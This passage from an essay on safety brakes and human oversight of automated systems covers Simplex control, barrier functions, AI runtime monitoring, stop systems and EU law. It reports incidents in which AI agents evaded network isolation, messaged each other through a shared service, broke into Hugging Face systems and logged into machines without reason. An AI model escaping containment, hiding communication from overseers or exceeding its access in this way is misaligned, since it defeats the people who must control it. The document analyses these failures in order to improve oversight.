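The safety margin has to be based on what the backup controller can handle. A more skilled controller may be able to fly safely beyond those limits, but if it fails there, the backup takes over an aircraft it can't save. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by then. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary one can stabilise. One drawback of this design is that some of the normal controller's ability goes unused.

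Sha also illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Bubble Sort, a slow program that is easy to verify, backs up a much faster one that is not. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter them. When it finishes, a verified routine checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the fast program runs over its time limit, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The result is correct however bad the fast program is, and Sha points out that this would still hold if a human did the sorting.

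He counts human operators among the components that engineers can't verify. After major surgery, for example, a patient may press a button to get a painkiller from a pump when the pain is severe. The drug can be lethal, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The team view keeps people involved mainly because they can adapt, while in Simplex a person can be one more unpredictable input whose effects the brake has to limit. The two views are compatible in the pump, where the patient decides when to take the drug within limits that prevent an overdose, but they conflict when an operator has a good reason to go beyond the limit.

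Simplex needs three further guarantees. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the backup. The backup must run in time to keep the system safe. The backup must also work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur, though this guarantee doesn't cover faults they didn't anticipate.

Designers also need a rule for handing control back, and it should be stricter than the rule for taking it. Suppose a vehicle's monitor brakes when the margin falls to 2 m and releases the brakes as soon as the margin is above 2 m. The complex controller speeds up, the monitor brakes again, and the vehicle keeps lurching with a margin of about 2 m. A gap between the two thresholds prevents this. For example, the backup might keep control until the margin has stayed above 20 m for three seconds and the complex controller's next command also passes the check.

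If a fault caused the takeover, waiting three seconds is little evidence that the fault is gone. The designer can then make the return a hold point, where an operator finds out what happened before the complex controller resumes. The system should also report every takeover, because a backup that takes over from a failing controller forty times a day without reporting it hides the fault, much as automatic refilling hid a leak in Bainbridge's example.

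### The control barrier condition

Simplex in its basic form switches from one controller to the other all at once. Control engineers have a smoother method, the control barrier function, which narrows the range of permitted actions as danger approaches. Its condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The safety margin, *h*, is a number that engineers calculate from the system's current state. It is positive while the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The term d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes over time *t*, and it depends on the action the system takes. The designer chooses the function α, which must be zero when *h* is zero and increase as *h* increases. The minus sign means that the margin may shrink, but no faster than α(*h*). This limit becomes stricter as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all.

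The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, where γ is a constant. If γ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 m may shrink at up to 10 m/s, and a margin of 2 m at up to 1 m/s. If the system starts with a positive margin and always meets the condition, at worst the margin decays towards zero without crossing it.

For the vehicle, the margin is the distance *d* to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

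Let *u* be the vehicle's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance to the obstacle shrinks at *v*, and the braking distance grows at *vu*/*a*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives a limit on the acceleration:

*u* ≤ *a*(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the limit for a vehicle that is still travelling at 20 m/s when it reaches each distance.

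| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration, γ = 0.5 | Highest permitted acceleration, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² | +25 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | +15 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | +5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

Forced braking starts at 40 + 20/γ metres. With γ at 0.5, that is 80 m, which is before the driver's last useful warning at 70 m, so the brake is gentle and safe but always acts first. With γ at 2, the driver may hold their speed until 50 m. For the driver's 70 m point to come first, γ has to be above about 0.67. An engineer might set γ for passenger comfort and, in doing so, also decide whether the driver or the machine acts first.

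The guarantee also depends on the model being right. On ice the same vehicle might decelerate at only 2 m/s², so its braking distance at 20 m/s would be 100 m instead of 40 m. At 60 m from the obstacle, the system would calculate a margin of 20 m when the true margin was −40 m. Response delay adds a smaller error, which the designer can cover by subtracting another 2 m. There must also always be an available action that meets the condition. On a dry road, full braking meets it because it keeps the margin constant.

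### A late brake for pilots and an early one for reactor crews

The US Air Force uses an automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters. The system compares the aircraft's path with stored terrain data and is designed to act about as late as possible. If the aircraft is about to reach the point where it could no longer pull up in time, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot. A warning would not be enough, because the pilot may be disoriented, or unconscious after a hard turn.

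Its designers ranked their requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a brake that interrupted them would be dangerous and would soon make them want to switch it off. When avoiding a crash conflicts with leaving a competent pilot alone, the system leaves the pilot alone, so it will miss some collisions that an earlier trigger would have prevented. Sha's rule has the opposite priority, since it rejects every command that might lead to instability.

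The late trigger leaves the pilot largely in charge. The system does nothing while the pilot could still recover the aircraft, so by the time it acts there is hardly any human decision left to pre-empt. The trigger can come this late because the system responds quickly and reliably. If the pull-up took five seconds to begin, the trigger would have to come five seconds earlier and would interrupt many dives that the pilot had under control.

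Nuclear engineers design plants so that automatic systems keep them safe for a set period after an accident begins, with no action from the operators. During this grace period, the systems shut the reactor down and start the cooling while the crew work out what has happened. In terms of Hollnagel's time condition, the grace period increases the time available rather than the speed at which people must evaluate, choose and act.

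Bainbridge's observations suggest how long the grace period should be. If a crew needs fifteen minutes to get a feel for the plant, as her manual operators did, and ten more to find and carry out a response, twenty minutes is too short. The period also has to allow for a wrong first diagnosis, which would take several more minutes.

The fighter brake acts last because acting early would take decisions away from a pilot who could still make them well. The reactor brake acts first because shutting down rarely takes away anything the crew would want to keep except output. The timing depends largely on whether the system has a good safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air and wait, but a reactor can shut down. Its fuel still produces heat after shutdown, so the reactor stays safe only while the cooling works.

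Automatic brakes can cause harm, for instance when they act on a faulty sensor. But the engineers' case for them is very hard to rebut when a hazard develops faster than people can react, the safety margin can be measured, and the automatic response has been verified. Removing the brake would not return control to the driver at 30 m/s, who could not have stopped in time.

### Safe states and margins for software

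Engineers apply the same idea to AI agents under the name runtime enforcement. A separate program between the model and its tools checks each proposed action before it runs. A typical rule has a trigger (the agent tries to delete something), a condition (the target is a live database) and a consequence (block the action, or wait for a person). Engineers can verify such a rule without understanding the model. The example rule would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if it had covered the programming interface as well as the dashboard.

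Some software tasks also resemble Sha's sorting example in that checking an answer is much easier than finding it. An agent might write a long mathematical proof that a small, trusted program can check line by line. The lender, by contrast, has no quick way to check whether an application deserved approval. Its best evidence is whether the borrower repays, which it learns years later and only for the applications it approved.

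When nobody can check whether an action is correct, Sha's alternative is to check whether the system could recover from it. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is whether someone could undo the action. Someone can undo an edit to a file that has a backup, but not the deletion of a file's only copy. Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours. A monitor could let an agent take reversible actions and stop it before irreversible ones. But many actions are only partly reversible. A sender can apologise for an email but not take it back, and a lender may reverse a refusal after the applicant has already lost the flat.

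Margins are even harder to measure. A car approaches a wall gradually, but an agent can go from harmless to ruinous in a single command. It can also take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together are not. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying cases in which a model had previously taken improper actions. The system caught considerably more of them than before, and the company judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other live machines without a good reason. It also tried some machines that belonged to other employees but failed to get in. Such an agent logs in to machines as part of its ordinary work, so it is difficult to say at which login the margin reached zero.

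The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes another of the company's checks. As a rule, staff who use its coding agent Codex must also use Auto-Review, a tool that assesses potentially risky operations and refers them back to the user. Auto-Review can catch dangers that no fixed rule lists. But a tool that assesses risk can't be as simple as a pressure limit, so it loses some of what made Simplex attractive. A sensible design would use plain rules for the few actions that must never happen and leave the doubtful cases to a more complex reviewer.

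The operator's time is one margin in a decision system that is easy to measure. For the lender's reviewer, let *h* be the working minutes left in the day minus the minutes of review already waiting. At the start of an eight-hour day with an empty queue, *h* is 480. Each file the software releases to the reviewer lowers *h* by three. While the reviewer works at the expected speed, the time left and the work waiting fall at the same rate, so *h* stays the same.

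The barrier condition then limits the pace. If *h* may shrink by at most a sixtieth of itself per minute, the software may release 2.7 files a minute first thing in the morning. After 100 files, *h* is 180 and the limit is one a minute. After 150, *h* is 30 and the limit is one every six minutes, and the total for the day never exceeds 160. Full braking stops the car's margin from shrinking, but time keeps passing when the software stops releasing files. A half-hour interruption uses up 30 minutes of margin, so the lender needs to keep some time in reserve.

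This protects the reviewer's chance to judge each file. It can't tell anyone whether the judgement was right.

### Stopping a running model

If nobody can define the margin well enough to set automatic limits, an organisation can at least try to stop the machine quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI found that it had been slow to stop one of its own agents. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training used a gap in its network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. About 12 minutes after a question first got through, the monitoring system raised an alert, and an employee confirmed seeing it three minutes after that. The automatic stop that should have come next did not happen, so the agent kept running until employees shut the job down manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

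OpenAI has since described a central stopping system in *Control Room*, and the wider safeguards around it in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Control Room halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to remove it.

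The design meets Sha's requirements better than the earlier one. The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into their program. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Engineers call this failing closed. It also meets Bainbridge's demand that machines fail obviously, since every researcher would notice at once.

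However, the 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to stop the job. If staff had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert in the September incident, the agent's run would have ended about 16 minutes after its first successful query, instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. Detection and acknowledgement would have taken nearly all of those 16 minutes, so a faster stop mechanism would have saved very little time.

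The rule for making the decision therefore matters more than the cache. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out a procedure for the highest-priority alerts, which indicate a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams receive the alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The procedure is right to favour a pause when the teams are unsure. But the activity can continue during those 30 minutes, whereas a reactor shuts down before its crew investigate.

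By November OpenAI had moved closer to the nuclear approach for one kind of breach. 日本時事新聞 reports that if monitoring detects that a model in a research environment has reached the internet, the system now alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. This suits a training run, which can usually wait, though the pause takes time and leaves expensive hardware idle. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records between databases could leave neither copy complete, so its designers would need to divide the work into steps that are each safe to stop after.

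Even an immediate order to halt might come too late. PocketOS lost its database in about a quarter of the time that Control Room may take. Having many agents makes this worse. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds. A halt system can limit how long an incident lasts, but protection against actions that do immediate damage has to be in place beforehand, through limits on what the agents can reach.

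OpenAI relied on such limits in July 2026, and they failed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's models were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in some cases, from one another. But agents left each other messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages. The models also got online through that service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The barrier between the agents depended on a service they could all use, the kind of shared component that safety engineers try to eliminate. The company has since added layers of isolation and has its strongest models try to break through them.

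This need for constant testing is a difference from the older cases. An agent searching for a way to finish its task may find a gap in its safety brake, even if it wasn't looking for one, whereas cars and reactors don't search for ways around their safety systems. The designers' list of possible faults therefore has to include whatever a capable model might try, and it grows with each new model.

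A model is also harder to stop once it runs outside a company's own research computers. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch could shut down a large model, because such models run in data centres around the world that engineers built to have no single point of failure, and the developer may not control all of them. The monitoring that would trigger the switch also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it uses roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the models being monitored, which gives a company under pressure a reason to monitor less.

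In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that the company wants safety cases before it continues any training run of this kind at the frontier. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An engineer who sets a car's brake at 42 m can measure the speed, the response time and the grip of the tyres, but nobody yet has an equivalent list for a model that is still in training.

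## The accountability view: a person must be able to stop the decision

On the accountability view, when a decision matters a great deal to someone, a person who will answer for it must be able to understand it, change it and, if necessary, halt the system that produced it. An automatic brake can keep a machine within safe limits and still leave nobody who can explain or reverse its decisions. On this view, that is a serious fault even if the machine is usually right.

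Suppose the lender's software gets 99% of its 1,200 daily decisions right, while a team of reviewers working without it would get 97% right, so the software makes 12 mistakes a day and the team would make 36. A supporter of the accountability view can accept these figures and still object to letting the software work alone, because the lender owes an explanation and a correction to anyone it has wrongly refused, even if it decided 1,188 other cases correctly.

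Software errors also tend to affect many cases, unlike a tired reviewer's misreading of one file. A faulty rule gives the same wrong answer for every applicant it fits until somebody stops it, and earlier accuracy figures won't reveal the fault if the rule has changed since. Being able to halt the system can therefore be worthwhile even if reviewers rarely improve on individual decisions.

The last argument is about blame. If nobody could have prevented a harmful decision, either nobody answers for it and the victim has no redress, or the organisation unfairly blames someone who had no real control.

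The drawback is that a reviewer who can correct a wrong refusal can also overturn a right one. Human review also works only if the person in charge has real control, which is hard to define.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it gained wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They give the example of a person in the loop who must push a button when a light goes on but lacks the information and options to control anything.

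Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, because someone may see a strong reason to go outside and still be unable to. A process produced by brainwashing is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process to include the machines people act through, which gave them two conditions for meaningful human control.

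They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. But most of the wolves stood in snow, and the program had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

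A credit score could fail in the same way. If it relied on postcodes, it might predict repayment well on average and still lead the lender to refuse a reliable borrower from a poor district. The lender's legitimate reason for refusing someone is that they probably can't repay, and the score would not be tracking that. Testing the score on past files might not reveal the problem if they contained the same pattern, so high average accuracy doesn't establish that a system is under control in this sense.

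The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment, as it does for a drunk driver who chose to drink knowing they would drive.

Splitting this understanding between people creates a gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the lender, the programmers might know that the score works badly for self-employed applicants and expect the reviewer to catch the errors, while the reviewer believes it works for everyone. The errors then go through even though both the programmers and the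 reviewer are conscientious.

Operators also have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. The lender's reviewer could work out on the first morning that 24 seconds a file is too little time. If they report this and the manager changes nothing, the manager is largely responsible for the unread files.

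Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about whether the person must be present when the machine acts. Some want an operator to decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens. Others think commanders keep enough control if they follow proper planning procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders can yet assess these weapons well enough. For loans, the UK regulator seems right not to count designing a system as involvement in its decisions, because a refusal can depend on facts about one applicant that no designer anticipated.

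Control also does not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable because of that control.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a more practical test for a manager deciding whether a particular reviewer can do the job. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the lender's reviewer and adds the nearest provisions of the EU's AI Act, mostly following the paper's own matching.

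| Condition | What the overseer must have | The lender's reviewer | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | Can click "reject", but has 24 seconds to find a reason | Overriding outputs and stopping the system (Article 14); authority (Article 26) |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the remedy | Sees a score and little else | Understanding the system and its output (Article 14); competence and training (Article 26) |
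| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and carry it out | Works eight hours without a break | Partly covered by the power to override and by awareness of automation bias (Article 14) |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk, with due regard to other interests | Has a target of 1,200 files to meet | Little direct equivalent, though penalties give an incentive |

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. If the reviewer lacks one of them, the lender can't fairly blame the reviewer for the outcome, even if the job description assigns the reviewer responsibility. The definition deliberately doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot may need a stop button while a university admissions tool may only need a committee that can disregard its output.

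People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These findings don't show whether having a choice helps people prevent crashes. But if an organisation gives overseers no real choice, they may feel that the outcome depends less on them.

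Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers may pay more attention if they expect to explain themselves, but may also avoid overriding the machine if every override requires a report. A lender could reduce this bias by asking overseers to give reasons for a random sample of cases where they accepted the machine's decision, as well as for overrides. Time pressure weakens oversight more directly, because it limits what overseers know about a decision and, if they have only a moment to override it, takes away their power to do so.

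### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking
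- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The stop function makes the engineers' safe state a legal requirement. The provision on automation bias is weaker, because a reviewer can know all about the bias and still have only 24 seconds per file. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the list singles out one bias when exhaustion and lack of motivation matter too. None of the list's five items mentions caseload. A court could still find that 24 seconds makes oversight ineffective, but the Act sets no numerical threshold.

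Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must therefore give someone permission to press the override button, as well as buying software that has one.

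These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

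One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it deals with quality management. Companies therefore still have no official standard for human oversight.

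Another law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already protects the lender's applicants. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

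Reviewing decisions on request takes far less time than reviewing all of them. If the lender refuses 300 applicants a day and a tenth of them object, the reviewer has 30 files to check, which takes an hour and a half. But the other 270 get no review, and some of them may not know they could have asked for one.

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person click "approve" or "reject", or by buying its scores from another company. The EU's Court of Justice limited the second option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise an applicant might get no explanation, because the agency could claim it had decided nothing and the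 bank couldn't explain the score.

The ruling is based on what the bank did with the score, and by the same reasoning a person's nominal click of approval is a poor defence. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing on the 2026 amendments by the law firm White & Case, reports that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

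### Brakes for power grids and water systems

In May 2023 Microsoft proposed that governments require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) sets out four steps:

1. The government defines which systems need brakes. Microsoft suggested starting with systems that act on large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, run at least partly on their own, and could cause large-scale harm.
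2. The law requires developers to build in brakes, so that a system can disengage or shut down if it behaves in unintended ways.
3. The government ensures that operators test and monitor these systems, and that people can remain in control at all times.
4. The systems run only in licensed data centres, whose operators must provide a second, separate way to intervene if the brakes in the application fail.

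The fourth step would give the brakes the independence that safety engineers insist on, much as OpenAI's Control Room does. Licensing would also have affected competition. Microsoft runs a large cloud business, though it said infrastructure operators could also qualify for licences.

Microsoft compared its brakes to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854, which caught the car as soon as the cable was cut. The comparison supports automatic brakes better than it supports human control, because Otis's brake worked without anyone deciding to use it. An elevator also has an obvious safe state, whereas cutting off a power grid's controller could cause a blackout. Microsoft's other example, school buses with emergency brakes and drivers trained to use them, is closer to the accountability view.

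Microsoft anticipated the worry that a very capable AI might get around its safety brakes. It replied that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude and concluded that neither was capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. It also called for continued research and testing. But that reply depended on the models of 2023, and after the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, anyone defending safety brakes can't assume that models are too weak to get past them.

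Parts of the proposal have since appeared in official texts, whether or not Microsoft influenced them. Nine security agencies from the US and six allied countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes, such as dams and water treatment. The agencies' starting point is that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise owners to:

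- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop
- add points at which a person can intervene when AI is changing the control logic
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems
- keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control

CISA and its partners combine human control with engineered limits because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, a worry Bainbridge raised in 1983. They list maintaining those skills among the benefits of keeping people involved.

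Under the guidance, operators should also compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 readings a day, ten of which show a real fault. If it flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the healthy readings, it raises about 109 alarms, and only one in twelve is real. At three minutes each, checking them would take nearly five and a half hours. That many alarms could prevent operators from staying in charge, which is what the warning system is meant to ensure.

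Microsoft had asked for binding law, but the agencies' document is only advice. The EU's AI Act will legally require a stop function in high-risk AI for critical infrastructure from December 2027. Neither the agencies nor the EU has adopted Microsoft's proposal for licensed data centres.

### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a suitable person can do the job. Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that the evidence shows people can't perform the functions the policies give them (Green, 2022). The policies make matters worse by providing "a false sense of security". An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a human will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when the algorithm fails.

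If Green is right, a nominal reviewer may be worse than none. The lender can tell a regulator that a person approved every decision, when it would otherwise have to defend its software on the software's own merits.

Green makes a similar point about Google's automated bans on Gmail accounts, noting that the human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Incentives can undermine oversight too. In the opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, while workplaces penalise that person. She also cites a report that OpenAI had dismissed several contractors who had used AI to grade its models' answers instead of grading them themselves.

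Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It must then submit this justification for public review through a democratic process, and get approval there before it can adopt the algorithm.

This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to automate. An agency that planned to give each reviewer 1,200 files a day would have to show beforehand that reviewers catch errors at that pace, and it probably couldn't. However, Green wrote about governments, and a private lender has no comparable democratic body to approve its software. Approval in advance also doesn't help an applicant whom an approved system wrongly refuses. That applicant still needs a person with the power to change the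 decision, so institutional review can complement human oversight but can't fully replace it.

### Mending the role

Defenders of oversight reply that Green's evidence counts against badly designed jobs, which designers can improve. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators identified a machine's errors. They warn against dismissing oversight before it is clear what effective oversight requires. An organisation could check which of their conditions is missing and fix it, for example by training overseers on known machine errors or by giving fairness checks to someone who doesn't also have to fill vacancies.

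Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people who would oversee AI what they needed. In four workshops, specialists in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each. That left under 15 seconds per answer, even less than the lender's reviewer gets. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that gave them something to judge, such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or focusing on borderline cases.

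The participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these needs with research on job design to produce twelve considerations for designing oversight software. The workshops show what a few specialists found tolerable, but they don't provide the evidence Green asks for, that software built this way would help anyone catch more errors.

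Another way to fix the person's role is to send people only the cases where they can help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The machine acts on its own when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when there are more. For some tasks, restricting people's choices like this made the combined decisions more accurate.

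If 1,040 of the lender's files produced a single answer, the reviewer would have three minutes for each of the remaining 160. But at a chosen probability of 95%, up to 60 of the 1,200 sets a day could, on average, lack the correct answer. When the only options are "approve" and "reject", such a set is either empty or contains only the wrong answer. Unless the lender sends empty sets to a person, all of these mistakes could go through without review.

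The reviewer would have become effective by no longer reviewing most of the applicants. That may be a good trade-off for someone whose main concern is accuracy. On the accountability view, it is acceptable only if the other 1,040 applicants can still reach a person with the time and authority to change the result.

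## The efficiency view: let the machine decide where it does better

On the efficiency view, the lender should let its software decide the other 1,040 files alone if it decides them better than a reviewer would. Supporters of this view value a person's involvement only for what it adds, and they weigh the mistakes a review prevents against the delay it causes.

Suppose the lender keeps to its pace limit of 160 files a day while 1,200 arrive. The backlog grows by 1,040 files a day and reaches 20,800 after 20 working days. Someone who applies then will wait 130 working days, about six months, for an answer. Many applicants will lose the flat or car they wanted to pay for while they wait, including some whom the software would have correctly approved on the first morning.

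Delay can also damage health. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. This is a favourable case for automation because each change of dose depends largely on a number that patients can measure at home. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) accepts that in cybersecurity an AI system may even have to act by itself for lack of time.

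### When a reviewer adds errors

People also judge inconsistently, and a reviewer who can correct the machine can overrule it when it is right. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of the machine's right decisions that the reviewer overturns.

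If the lender's software is 99% accurate, it makes 12 mistakes a day. A reviewer who corrects half of them removes six errors, but adds errors overall if they also overturn more than six of the 1,188 correct decisions, or about 0.5%. If the software improves to 99.9%, that threshold falls to 0.05%, or about three correct decisions overturned in a five-day week. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore start adding errors overall as the software improves. However, the formula treats all errors alike. If a wrong refusal does far more damage than a wrong approval, a reviewer who prevents wrong refusals might be worth having even if total errors rise.

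Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors apply this reasoning to medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay from August 2026. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including taking a history, making a diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who correct it will make care worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found this pattern across many kinds of task. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that such AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

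Their evidence is weaker on whether patients end up healthier. Most of it comes from simulated cases, as they acknowledge, and in one comparison the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI aid improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI.

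### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The theory behind the efficiency view goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to divide the work of air traffic control between people and machines. According to its list of eleven abilities, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

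Used as a rule, the list assigns each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. The entries have dated, since machines now recognise patterns in X-rays well, but the rule still works with a new list. The original report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), conceded that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. It also warned about leaving people to supervise them. According to its foreword, readers might dispute the report's view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines should perhaps do the monitoring.

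A list of this kind only assigns whole tasks. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten ways for a human and a computer to share a task. Their scale is usually given in a later form, as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
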